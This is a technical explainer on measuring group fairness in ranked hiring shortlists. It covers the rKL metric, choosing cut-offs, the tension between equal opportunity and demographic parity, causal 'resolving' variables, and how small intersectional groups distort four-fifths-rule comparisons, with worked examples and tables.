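rKL = (1 ÷ Z) × sum over cut-offs of D(i) ÷ log₂ i

Dividing by log₂ i gives shorter lists more weight, so the top 10 counts twice as much as the top 100. Dividing by Z, the largest value the sum could take, keeps rKL between 0 (proportional) and 1.

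Other researchers use different cut-offs. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi's *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes a version for LinkedIn's recruiter search that includes every position in the ranking. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) uses only the top 50, 100, 500 and 1,000, and sets Z to the sum of the weights.

A single rKL total can hide a reversal between cut-offs. Suppose half of a pool of 10,000 people are women, and an auditor computes rKL at cut-offs of 100 and 1,000, setting Z to the sum of the weights and using natural logarithms in D(i).

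| Ranking | Women in top 100 | Women in top 1,000 | rKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 400 | 0.057 |
| B | 30 | 600 | 0.057 |
| C | 70 | 400 | 0.057 |

Women are under-represented at both cut-offs in ranking A. In B they are under-represented in the top 100 but over-represented in the top 1,000, and in C the reverse is true. The value is the same for all three because, in an evenly split pool, a shortfall of women and an equal shortfall of men produce the same D(i). Geyik and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend also reporting the logarithm of each group's representation ratio, which is negative when the group is under-represented.

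In one example, Yang and Stoyanovich ranked criminal defendants by predicted risk of reoffending, so a high position was a disadvantage. For race, rKL was 0.17, which does not indicate whether Black defendants were concentrated at the top or the bottom. The result also depended on the formula. When they ranked defendants by prior arrests instead, rKL was only 0.04, but a similar measure based on absolute differences in shares was 0.23.

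Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2023), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, checked eleven measures against thirteen desirable properties. Of those that applied to it, rKL satisfied only one, boundedness, which means that its values stay within a fixed range. It lacks several properties that an auditor might take for granted:

- It does not distinguish a disadvantaged group from an advantaged one.
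- Moving a member of the protected group up the ranking can make the value worse, for instance when the group is already over-represented.
- A swap near the top need not count for more than a swap further down. If the cut-offs are 10, 20 and 30, exchanging the people in third and fourth place changes nothing.
- Values are not comparable between rankings of different lengths or pools with different group shares.

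The last of these is a particular problem for intersectional groups. Suppose an auditor compares the 20 Black women in the pool of 200 applicants with everyone else, at k = 20 only. If the employer selects no Black women, D is −log(0.9), or 0.105. D reaches its maximum of log(10), or 2.303, if all 20 places go to Black women. Complete exclusion therefore gives an rKL of 0.05 on a scale where 1 is the worst. Schumacher and colleagues warn that disadvantaging a small minority can produce values close to perfect fairness.

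By its formula, rKL is exactly zero only when every group has its proportional share at every cut-off in the sum. A higher value does not show which group is under-represented or at which cut-offs. In practice the value is rarely zero, partly because a short list must include a whole number of people from each group and so cannot match the pool's proportions exactly.

Measures that preserve direction can miss disproportionate selection at a particular k, because shortfalls and surpluses at different positions can cancel out. Exposure difference, for example, gives each position a weight that declines down the ranking, then subtracts one group's average weight from the other's. Schumacher and colleagues found that it identifies the disadvantaged group and gives more weight to changes near the top. But the difference can be zero when a group has a shortfall near the top and a surplus further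 down.

### Which cut-off should an audit use?

If an employer always interviews the same share of applicants, the audit should use that share as its cut-off. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a design for monitoring fairness in hiring, lets the user set k to the actual shortlist size. Geyik and colleagues suggest k = 25 for a search engine that displays 25 results per page. Whole-list averages are a poor replacement for a cut-off. In *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026), the average change in rank when a candidate's demographic details change mostly reflects movements deep in the list, which have little practical effect.

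When the cut-off varies between jobs, the share of the pool selected matters more than k itself. A shortlist of 25 is half of a pool of 50 but 1% of a pool of 2,500. If the lower-scoring group is a small part of each pool, the same ranking tool with the same score gap between groups could have an impact ratio of about 0.76 in the first pool and 0.43 in the second.

Pooling the jobs hides this. Suppose an employer fills two types of job, each with 100,000 applicants from the reference group and 100,000 from a group with an average score 0.3 lower. It selects half of the reference group for one type and 1% for the other. Across both types, it selects 51,000 people from the reference group and about 38,600 from the other group, a pooled ratio of 0.76. Nearly all the selections are for the less selective jobs, so the ratio of 0.43 in the selective jobs barely affects the pooled ratio. With the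 scores from the second row of the table, the pooled ratio would be 0.89, even though the group with the lower average is over-represented in the selective jobs.

An audit should therefore report each group's selection rate separately for each range of cut-offs the employer uses. Geyik and colleagues go further and argue that every group should have at least its proportional number of candidates, rounded down, in the top k for every k, because recruiters respond more to candidates they see earlier. They count the cut-offs at which a ranking breaks this condition. The count measures how often a group falls short, but not by how much, and it includes cut-offs that employers may never use.

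Auditors should also choose the cut-offs before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that supports the verdict they want. In the second row of the table, the 50% cut-off could be used to show that the tool disadvantages the group, and the 1% cut-off to show the opposite. A vendor that sells one tool to many employers may not know their cut-offs, but it can publish selection rates at several shares of the pool, such as 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, so each employer can use the one closest to its own practice. For tools that score candidates, New York City's audit rules instead compare groups at the median score, which is informative mainly for employers that select about half their applicants.

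## Why can a ranking pass equal opportunity and fail demographic parity?

A ranking that matches the ground truth exactly passes equal opportunity, because its top k includes everyone who counts as qualified. It still fails demographic parity if the ground truth puts a larger share of one group than of another in the top k. Which result to trust depends largely on whether the ground truth is a sound measure of who deserves a place.

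This example uses the same pool of 200 applicants for 20 interviews, but the true top 20 consists of 12 white men, 4 white women, 3 Black men and 1 Black woman. The employer's ranking places exactly these people in its top 20.

| Group | In the pool | Qualified and selected | Sensitivity | Selection rate | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 80 | 12 | 100% | 15% | 1.50 |
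| White women | 60 | 4 | 100% | 6.7% | 0.67 |
| Black men | 40 | 3 | 100% | 7.5% | 0.75 |
| Black women | 20 | 1 | 100% | 5% | 0.50 |

Black women get half their proportional share of the interviews, and their impact ratio is 0.33. No ranking could do better on equal opportunity.

Only one Black woman is qualified, so the group's sensitivity can only be 100% or 0%. If the employer interviews a different Black woman in her place, sensitivity drops from 100% to 0% while the selection rate stays at 5%. Because sensitivity here depends on one person, it is weak evidence about whether the ranking is fair.

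### How base rates link the two metrics

Everyone selected from a group is either a true positive or a false positive. The number of true positives is the group's sensitivity times its number of qualified members. The number of false positives is its false-positive rate, meaning the share of its unqualified members who are in the top k, times its number of unqualified members. Adding the two and dividing by the size of the group gives:

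selection rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

In the first section's example, 8 of the 80 white men were qualified. The employer selected 6 of those 8 and 3 of the other 72, so the formula gives 10% × 75% + 90% × 4.2%, or 11.25%, which matches the direct count of 9 out of 80.

Demographic parity requires the left side to be equal across groups, while equal opportunity requires only the sensitivities to be equal. Suppose that two groups have the same sensitivity and the same false-positive rate, a stricter condition known as equalized odds. Setting their selection rates equal then gives:

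(difference in base rates) × (sensitivity − false-positive rate) = 0

So either the base rates are equal or the ranking is useless because qualified people are no more likely to be selected than unqualified people. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) lists this among several impossibility results for demographic parity.

Equal opportunity alone is easier to combine with demographic parity because it allows false-positive rates to differ. Suppose two large groups have base rates of 15% and 5%, and the employer selects 10% of each with a sensitivity of 60% in both. The false-positive rates are then 1.2% and 7.4%, so an unqualified member of the group with the lower base rate is about six times as likely to get an interview as an unqualified member of the other group. The selection rate also limits sensitivity. If 15% of a group is qualified and only 10% gets an interview, its sensitivity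 cannot exceed 67%, and the same limit then applies to every other group under equal opportunity.

Equal opportunity and demographic parity are harder to satisfy together when groups have few qualified members. With 12, 4, 3 and 1 qualified members, the only sensitivities that all four groups can share are zero and 100%. A sensitivity of 100% would put 12 white men in the top 20, but parity allows only 8, so the ranking can meet both conditions exactly only at zero sensitivity, where no qualified candidate is interviewed.

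If the employer wants parity with the smallest loss of overall sensitivity, it replaces four qualified white men with two white women, one Black man and one Black woman from outside the true top 20. White men's sensitivity falls to 67% while every other group's stays at 100%, so the selection now passes demographic parity and fails equal opportunity. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the number of places is fixed, overall sensitivity falls by at most the share of the pool that loses a place, divided by the overall base rate. Here that limit is 2% ÷ 10%, or 20 percentage points, and the selection reaches it because every swap replaces a qualified person with an unqualified one.

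The employer could instead add interviews. Raising every group to white men's 15% interview rate would take ten more: five for white women, three for Black men and two for Black women. For equal opportunity, Goethals and colleagues warn that levelling up may require selecting everyone in the disadvantaged group. If the only qualified Black woman is ranked last among the 20 Black women in the pool, the employer has to interview all 20 to raise the group's sensitivity above zero.

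A system can also favour one group even when sensitivity is equal across groups. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) point out that a system could inflate the scores of everyone with a particular identity, and that an audit would miss this if it checked only whether qualified candidates kept their places. They therefore also test résumés that don't match the job and compare false-positive rates.

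### Two meanings of "qualified"

So far, "qualified" has meant being in the ground-truth top k. An auditor can instead use a fixed label that does not depend on k, such as whether someone could do the job, and this can change whether the ranking passes equal opportunity.

Suppose the first 50 people in the true order could do the job. They are 20 white men, 15 white women, 10 Black men and 5 Black women, which is a quarter of each group. The employer still interviews the true top 20.

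| Group | Interviewed | Sensitivity if "qualified" means the true top 20 | Able to do the job | Sensitivity if "qualified" means able to do the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 12 | 100% | 20 | 60% |
| White women | 4 | 100% | 15 | 27% |
| Black men | 3 | 100% | 10 | 30% |
| Black women | 1 | 100% | 5 | 20% |

With the fixed label, the same 20 interviews fail equal opportunity by a wide margin. Because the base rates are now equal, it is easy to satisfy both equal opportunity and demographic parity. Interviewing 8, 6, 4 and 2 able people from the four groups would give each group a selection rate of 10% and a sensitivity of 40%.

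That 40% is also the highest overall sensitivity possible, because only 20 of the 50 qualified applicants can be interviewed. Whenever k is smaller than the number of qualified applicants, overall sensitivity cannot exceed k divided by the number qualified. An auditor should therefore compare Black women's 20% with 40% rather than with 100%.

*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2023) uses a fixed label and requires the top k to contain the same expected share of each group's qualified members at every k. In its example, a clinic looks for people eligible for a medical trial. One group has 17 people with detailed test results, and the other has 8 people without such results. Under the model, the expected number of eligible people is four in each group, but the model can reliably identify them only in the first.

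Under demographic parity at k = 4, the top four include three people from the larger group and one from the smaller. In expectation, this selects 65% of the eligible people in the larger group and 15% in the smaller. The smaller group has a higher base rate, so a share of places based on head count is too low. Rastogi and Joachims' method selects 45% and 30%, with a slightly lower expected total of 3.0 eligible people instead of 3.2. Their guarantee assumes that human reviewers judge eligibility without error or bias, and they leave intersectional groups to future work.

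When "qualified" means the true top k, base rates change with the cut-off. In the example, Black women's base rate is 5% at k = 20, half the pool's average, and 25% at k = 50, equal to the average. An employer that copies the true order has a sensitivity of 100% for every group at both cut-offs, but fails demographic parity at k = 20 and meets it exactly at k = 50. If an imperfect ranking's sensitivity for Black women rises with k, the ranking may be no better at the larger k, because the set of qualified people has changed too. A fixed label avoids this problem, but someone has to set the threshold for being qualified.

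### When the ground truth is biased

Suppose the ground truth comes from managers' ratings, which put 12 white men, 4 white women, 3 Black men and 1 Black woman in the top 20. The ratings may be accurate. Or the managers may underrate women and Black applicants, and the true top 20 may be 8 white men, 6 white women, 4 Black men and 2 Black women, although the ratings still order people correctly within each group. The employer can follow the ratings, or it can meet demographic parity by taking the top-rated 10% of each group.

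| Employer's selection | Truly qualified if the ratings are accurate | Truly qualified if the ratings are biased |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the ratings (12, 4, 3, 1) | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Meets demographic parity (8, 6, 4, 2) | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

If the employer follows the ratings, an auditor who measures equal opportunity against those same ratings will find a sensitivity of 100% for every group, whichever column is correct. If the ratings are biased, the real sensitivity is 100% for white men and 50% for Black women, and the auditor has approved a selection that reflects the managers' discrimination. The selection would have failed demographic parity, because that metric doesn't use the ratings.

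If the ratings are accurate, demographic parity makes the employer turn away four better-qualified people. Parity counts only how many places each group gets, so an employer could pass by picking two Black women at random. When only one of the 20 Black women is qualified, a random pair has a 10% chance of including her. People hired at random may do worse in the job, which would seem to confirm the low ratings.

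The measured loss from parity therefore depends on what the auditor measures it against. *Resource-constrained Fairness* notes that any estimate of this loss assumes the ground truth is correct. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025), a mathematical model of hiring, separates the short-term effects of parity from its long-term effects, which it measures by candidates' true values instead of the biased signals the employer sees. The model includes those true values, but an employer usually has only the ratings.

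Goethals and colleagues describe one defence of demographic parity, which is that ground-truth data are often biased and that in some settings there is reason to expect equal rates across groups. They link it to a view known as "We're All Equal", which holds that groups have no innate differences. Even if that view is correct, unequal schooling or training can leave groups with different skills, and an accurate test would still find different base rates. The dispute is then about whether the employer should make up for disadvantages that arose before anyone applied.

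### Resolving variables

One way to make this choice explicit is to list the causes of a disparity and decide which are acceptable. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls a variable "resolving" if a protected attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. The paper's example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women's rate was slightly higher. If department choice is resolving, the overall gap is not evidence of discrimination by the university. Someone who thinks discrimination shaped women's choice of department would not treat that choice as resolving.

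The two metrics correspond roughly to different choices of resolving variables. If no variable is resolving, sex and race may not influence the selection by any route, which is a causal counterpart of demographic parity. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, they may influence the selection only through actual qualification. Kilbertus and colleagues describe this second condition as a counterpart of equalized odds, and equal opportunity is the half of equalized odds that applies to qualified people.

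They also prove that no criterion based only on group membership, features and true outcomes can determine in general whether the best possible predictor discriminates through a causal path that no resolving variable justifies. This holds even when the data are complete and the resolving variables are already chosen. Different causal histories can produce identical data, so an auditor needs assumptions about how the data arose.

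### Moving company applicants, defendants and patients

In 2020, Yang and colleagues applied this idea to intersectional groups and measured both demographic parity and equal opportunity at several cut-offs. Their main example is a simulated moving company that ranks 2,000 applicants by a qualification score. Sex and race affect the score directly, which represents discrimination, and sex also affects it through weight-lifting ability.

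In the simulation, being a woman lowers lifting ability by 1 point, and each point of lifting ability adds 0.8 to the score. The score also includes a direct penalty of 0.12 for women and 0.08 for Black applicants. Women therefore score 0.92 lower on average than men of the same race, and lifting accounts for 0.80 of that gap. Black women score 1.00 lower on average than white men.

The study also used real records of 4,162 criminal defendants with scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. Yang and colleagues ranked the lowest-risk defendants first, as if to prioritise them for release or support. The table gives each group's share of the pool and the range of its share of the top k across three cut-offs. The cut-offs are 50, 100 and 200 for the applicants, and 500, 1,000 and 1,500 for the defendants.

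| Group | Applicants: pool | Applicants: selected | Defendants: pool | Defendants: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 40% | 62–64% | 25% | 33–38% |
| White women | 23% | 6% | 6% | 7–8% |
| Black men | 23% | 27–28% | 59% | 46–49% |
| Black women | 14% | 3–9% | 10% | 8–10% |

Among the applicants, both groups of women are far below their proportional share. The 9% figure for Black women does not fit the other groups' figures, which add up to at least 95%, so Black women's share was probably nearer the bottom of the range. Among the defendants, Black men are the most clearly under-represented, and Black women are at or somewhat below their proportional share.

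To correct a ranking, Yang and colleagues estimate the causal effects and calculate the score each person would have had as a member of one reference group, here Black women. Everyone keeps the part of their score that the model does not explain. If lifting ability is resolving, the employer uses each person's measured ability, so a white man loses only the 0.20 points that reflect direct discrimination. If it is not, the calculation adjusts his lifting ability too, and he loses 1.00. A variable can also be resolving for one attribute but not another. For example, an employer might accept sex differences in lifting but correct racial ones.

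When lifting was treated as resolving, white men's representation ratio in the simulation fell to just over 1, while Black men's rose to 1.5. Women remained less likely to be selected than men because the correction did not remove differences in lifting. The higher ratio for Black men is odd because race has no effect on lifting in this simulation, so removing the direct racial penalty should have brought Black and white men level.

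In another version of the simulation, Black applicants lift more on average but still face the direct penalty. This advantage offsets some of the penalty, so the overall racial gap is smaller than the penalty alone would make it. If the two cancelled out, the ranking would meet demographic parity by race while still penalizing every Black applicant.

For the defendants, the disputed variable was the number of prior arrests. Treating it as resolving raised the selection rates of Black men and women and sharply lowered that of white men. Treating it as non-resolving, on the view that arrests reflect racial discrimination, produced a top 500 with only Black defendants. At the two larger cut-offs, all four groups had close to proportional representation.

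The 2020 version also ranks 15,675 people in a medical survey by their use of health care, to decide who gets extra help. White women had the highest selection rate and Black women the lowest. The correction brought the groups closer together, but it lowered the total score of the people selected by 14% to 19%. The loss was at most 10% in the other datasets; it was larger here because a few patients had extremely high scores. Whether the correction is right depends on why the groups use different amounts of care. If Black women use less care because they have less access to it, a ranking based on past use gives them less help than they need.

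### High sensitivity, skewed selection

Yang and colleagues then trained rankers with ListNet, a 2007 learning method. *Causal Intersectionality and Fair Ranking* (Yang, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2021), a revised version of the study, reports the sensitivities for the moving company at k = 200. The ranker trained and tested on unmodified data placed 90% of the qualified white men, 90% of the qualified Black men, 95% of the qualified white women and all of the qualified Black women in the top 200.

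The ranker did so well because it reproduced a skewed ground truth. If white men are 62% of the true top 200 and the ranker finds 90% of them, they take at least 56% of the places, although they are only 40% of the pool. The 2020 version says this ranker can be seen as achieving equal opportunity. The 2021 version limits this claim to "within gender groups" and warns that a group's sensitivity may be high because few of its members are in the top k.

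Rankers trained on corrected data worked well only if the new applicants' data were corrected too. Yang and colleagues measured this with average precision, which is higher when the ranking recovers more of the true top k, especially near the top. The unmodified ranker scored 77%. A ranker trained with lifting treated as non-resolving scored 27% on uncorrected data and 91% on corrected data. When lifting was treated as resolving, the ranker scored 68% on uncorrected data and 83% on corrected data.

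The method also depends on a correct causal model. It assumes, for example, that no unmeasured factor affects both lifting ability and the qualification score, which researchers generally cannot confirm from the data. Yang and colleagues accept this, but argue that anyone who assumes the world is already fairer, for instance by treating a variable as resolving, should bear the burden of proof. The moving company could answer that its staff have to lift heavy things, and US law may allow it to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

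Correcting new applicants' data requires the employer to know each person's race and sex. In *A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People*, Rus, Yates and de Rijke (2024) note that legal limits on access to such information make fairness methods hard to use in practice. Of the three methods they compared on recruitment data, only Yang and colleagues' needed this information when ranking new candidates. Rus, Yates and de Rijke (2026) later adapted methods that correct training data to handle intersectional groups, and found that they require much more computation as the number of attributes grows.

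Zhang and colleagues build fairness into the ranker's training instead, so the ranker does not need group labels to rank new people. They require two groups to have equal average exposure within the top k, where higher positions count for more. Like demographic parity, this condition does not depend on who is qualified. It compares only two groups, so it does not cover intersections.

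## How do small groups distort comparisons of selection rates?

In a group of 20, each extra person the employer picks raises the selection rate by 5 percentage points, and the rate can be zero by chance. If a small group happens to have the highest rate, every other group's impact ratio is calculated against it. The more small groups an audit compares, the larger the biggest gap tends to be, even when the ranking treats everyone alike.

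### Whole people

Each additional member selected raises a group's representation ratio by a fixed step:

step = (people in the pool) ÷ (k × group members in the pool)

In the pool of 200 with k = 20, each additional person selected raises the group's ratio by 0.5 for the 20 Black women and by 0.125 for the 80 white men. Black women's ratio can therefore be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on, but no value in between.

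The four-fifths rule is meant to allow a shortfall of up to a fifth, but in this pool it allows none. Only the exactly proportional mix of 20 interviews passes for all four intersectional groups: 8 white men, 6 white women, 4 Black men and 2 Black women. If a white man replaces one white woman, white women's impact ratio drops to 0.74.

If the employer has between 12 and 17 interviews to give, at least one group fails the test however the interviews are divided. With 15 interviews, choosing one Black woman gives Black women a rate of 5%, while the other 180 applicants average 7.8%. Choosing two raises the rate for Black women to 10% and lowers the average for the others to 7.2%.

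*Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) compares two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, an impact ratio of 0.67. One firm has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten of each. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have indicated adverse impact against men instead. The larger firm would need to replace three of the men it hired with women to pass.

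Some employers and agencies guard against this with an "N of 1" check, which recalculates the rates as if the employer had picked one more person from the minority group and one fewer from the majority. In the first section's example, where one Black woman got an interview and the group's impact ratio was 0.44, the recalculated rates are equal. The court in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* used similar reasoning when it refused to infer discrimination from a shortfall of two promotions. But the check is too lenient for very small groups. If the pool had only ten Black women and the employer interviewed none of them, one imaginary interview would raise their rate to 10%, and their complete exclusion would count as parity.

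### Chance

Suppose a ranking is blind to race and sex, and neither is related to the scores. The top 20 is then a random draw as far as these groups are concerned, and the number of Black women in it follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. The person in first place is not a Black woman with probability 180 ÷ 200. Given that, the same is true of second place with probability 179 ÷ 199, and so on down to twentieth place:

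P(no Black women) = (180 ÷ 200) × (179 ÷ 199) × … × (161 ÷ 181) ≈ 0.109

So a blind selection leaves out all 20 Black women about 11% of the time. The same distribution gives the other outcomes:

| Black women in the top 20 | Representation ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 4 or more | 2 or more | 12% |

Black women get half their proportional share or less 38% of the time. This happens to white men only 4% of the time, because their group is four times as large. If the pool, the groups and k were all ten times as large, the figure for Black women would fall below 1%.

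Random variation of this kind affects audits of real data too. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) randomly split the COMPAS records of criminal defendants into training and test sets 20 times, training and auditing a classifier each time. They counted a gap of more than 10 percentage points as a violation. For one small intersectional group, about half the splits produced a violation, although the splits differed only in which defendants were in each set. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses the term "resolution limit" for the point at which the uncertainty in a measurement exceeds the disparity being measured.

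Small groups distort sensitivity more than the selection rate because the denominator of sensitivity includes only the group's qualified members. If qualification is unrelated to race and sex, the true top 20 is also a random draw, so the table above also applies to the number of qualified Black women. In 11% of such pools, no Black women are qualified, so their sensitivity is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. In another 27%, only one is qualified, so their sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%, as in the previous section's example.

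Measured sensitivity is still unreliable with only two qualified Black women. If a ranker has a 75% chance of finding any qualified person, whatever their group, and finds each independently, the measured sensitivity for Black women will be 100% in 56% of cases, 50% in 38% and zero in 6%, but never the correct 75%.

An undefined value is easy to overlook in a summary score. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a measure that averages only over groups with a defined value, so a group with no qualified members does not affect the equal-opportunity version.

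### The reference group

The four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) compares each group's selection rate with that of the group with the highest rate. That group is often small, because small groups' rates vary most.

Take a group of five people, each with a 40% chance of selection. The group shows a rate of 60% or more whenever at least three of them succeed:

P(3, 4 or 5 of 5) = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 ≈ 0.32

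Suppose the pool also has a group of several thousand people with the same 40% chance of selection. Its observed rate will be close to 40%, but about 32% of the time the group of five will have a rate of 60% or higher by chance. The large group's impact ratio is then 0.67 or lower, so it appears to fail the four-fifths rule even though both groups were treated equally. With three separate groups of five, the chance that at least one reaches 60% rises to 68%.

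The same thing can happen in the pool of 200. Start from the proportional selection and replace one white man with a Black woman. Black women now have a rate of 15%, and every other group fails:

| Group | Interviewed | Selection rate | Representation ratio | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 7 | 8.75% | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| White women | 6 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Black men | 4 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
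| Black women | 3 | 15% | 1.50 | 1.00 |

White women and Black men have exactly their proportional share of the interviews, but an auditor who looked only at impact ratios would report adverse impact against both. The representation ratio avoids this problem because the whole pool's selection rate is fixed at 10%. Auditors can also restrict the comparison group to groups above a minimum size, while still reporting every group's rate. But an employer who really does favour a small group would then look fairer to the others than it is.

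### Many groups

Dividing a pool into more groups makes it more likely that at least one will have an extreme selection rate by chance. If the 200 applicants belonged to ten groups of 20, each group would have an 11% chance of getting no interviews from a blind ranking. On average, about one of the ten groups would get none.

The gap between the highest and lowest rates grows with the number of groups for the same reason. If each group has 50 people and everyone has a 40% chance of selection, the expected gap is about 8 percentage points between two groups, 18 across six and 21 across ten.

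Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found this error in their own work, *AgentFairBench*. They tested how language models acting as agents treat otherwise identical job applicants, borrowers and patients whose names suggest one of six combinations of race and sex. An early draft measured noise as the difference between two repeat runs. The spread of scores across the six groups was about 2.4 times that difference, which they took as substantial disparity. But six random draws usually have a wider spread than two. Morla and colleagues prove that with normally distributed noise and no true disparity, the expected ratio is 2.25. They correct the error by measuring noise across as many draws as there are groups.

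Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures that summarise differences across many groups in one number, including the largest gap, the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, the average distance from the mean and the variance. All six overstate the true differences on average. For example, if every group has the same true rate, an observed rate that is 4 points too high increases the average distance from the mean, and so does one that is 4 points too low. These errors cannot cancel out because distances are never negative. Lum and colleagues prove the overstatement using Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of convex functions such as the absolute value.

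For the variance, they derive the exact size of the overstatement:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

The sampling variance of a group's rate is p(1 − p) ÷ n, where p is the true rate and n is the number of people in the group. When every group in the pool of 200 has a true rate of 10%, the variance averages 0.0023 across the four groups, and almost half of that comes from Black women, who make up a tenth of the pool. The square root of the average is 4.8 percentage points, so an auditor should expect the rates to differ by nearly half their own size by chance alone.

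Lum and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations. They split 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups and averaged 1,000 runs for each setting. Every measure was too high, and the error grew with the number of groups because each group became smaller. An attribute with many categories, such as language, could therefore look like a worse source of unfairness than one with few, such as age, even if the true differences were identical. The pattern is less predictable when group sizes are uneven, since an attribute with few categories can still have one or two tiny ones.

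#### Subtracting the noise

Because the overstatement of the variance has a known form, an auditor can subtract it:

corrected variance = observed variance − average estimated sampling variance

If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero. The statistician William Cochran introduced the formula in 1954, and researchers later used it to combine results from separate studies.

In the first section's example, the four selection rates were 11.25%, 10%, 10% and 5%. Their variance is 0.0008, and the average estimated sampling variance is 0.0018, so the corrected variance is zero. The rates vary less than chance alone would produce on average, even though Black women's impact ratio is 0.44. The ranking may still treat the groups unequally, because with only 20 interviews, a fairly large true difference could give the same result.

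The correction can also fail for small groups because an auditor doesn't know the true selection rate and has to estimate sampling variance from the observed one. If the employer interviews none of the 20 Black women, their estimated sampling variance is 0 × 1 ÷ 20, or zero, so the formula subtracts nothing for them even though their rate is the least certain.

Auditors often use bootstrapping to put an interval around their estimate. They resample people at random from each group, allowing repeats, recalculate the measure, and do this many times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval, which should contain the true value about 95% of the time. Lum and colleagues tested this with 5,000 people in 100 groups, with either 50 people in every group or between 10 and 90. The true rates were either all 80% or spread from 10% to 90%. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulations in which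 the interval contained the true variance.

| Groups | No correction | Corrected | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal true rates | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal true rates | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, different true rates | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, different true rates | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all groups had the same true rate, the ordinary intervals never included the true value, and subtracting the noise once did not help. Each bootstrap sample contains the randomness of the original data plus more from the resampling. The double-corrected version subtracts both, which together are almost twice the original sampling variance.

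Lum and colleagues then audited a model that predicts income from US census records, using five racial groups, eight age groups and the 40 combinations of the two. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test data. The ordinary intervals showed clear differences in sensitivity by race and by age, but the intervals with the double correction included zero.

Lum and colleagues warn that when an inflated measure shows a gap that isn't there, retraining a model to remove it may make the model less accurate for every group. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* describes a related problem, "fairness overfitting", in which a model learns to cancel random differences in its training data that won't recur among new people.

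### How often does the four-fifths rule get it wrong?

The four-fifths rule uses one threshold for groups of every size. *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) reports that an advisory committee first suggested the rule because statistical tests might be too difficult for many of the people enforcing employment rules. The EEOC adopted it without a formal study of how it would behave.

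Greenberg (1979), in *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, calculated the chances of two kinds of error when the rule is applied to two or three groups. A false alarm occurs when the groups have equal true selection rates but the rule indicates adverse impact. A missed case occurs when the true rates differ but the rule indicates no adverse impact. He found that the chances of both errors could be large. He also calculated how many applicants each of up to ten groups would need before equally treated groups could be expected to pass.

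A calculation shows how both errors depend on group size. Suppose the reference group is so large that its observed rate is exactly 10%. A false alarm occurs when the other group also has a true rate of 10% but fails the rule. A missed case occurs when its true rate is 5% but it passes.

| Members of the other group | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39% | 26% |
| 200 | 14% | 4% |
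| 2,000 | 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

Missed cases are more common when the true ratio is just under the threshold. A group of 200 with a true selection rate of 7.5%, which gives a ratio of 0.75, still passes about 43% of the time.

These figures treat each person's selection as independent, whereas a top-k cut fixes the total. *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, published in the same journal issue as Greenberg's study, assumes a predetermined number of places and gives a model for the exact error probabilities. The same assumption makes it possible to calculate how often the rule signals adverse impact against some group when a blind ranking fills 20 places from the pool of 200:

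| Comparison | Mixes that pass | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 7, 8 or 9 women | 47% |
| Black and white applicants | 6 Black applicants | 80% |
| All four intersectional groups | 8, 6, 4 and 2 | 98% |

An employer who selected people at random would fail the intersectional check 98% of the time. All the distortions in this section contribute to that rate. A single person can move a small group across the threshold, and chance changes how many people are selected from each group. The check also compares every group with the one that happened to have the highest selection rate, and comparing four groups creates more chances to fail than comparing two.

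Roth and colleagues simulated a more realistic process in which applicants had to pass two stages, with pools of 200, 400 or 2,000 people. Minority and majority scores came from identical distributions, so every signal of adverse impact was a false alarm. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority group, and a test selection rate of 30% or 10%, false alarms occurred 10% to 35% of the time. A single blind cut of 20 people from such a pool would produce a false alarm of adverse impact against the minority group 27% of the time, which is within that range. In the simulations, the problem was worst in pools of 200 to 400 with fewer than 50 hires, and also requiring statistical significance removed many of the false alarms.

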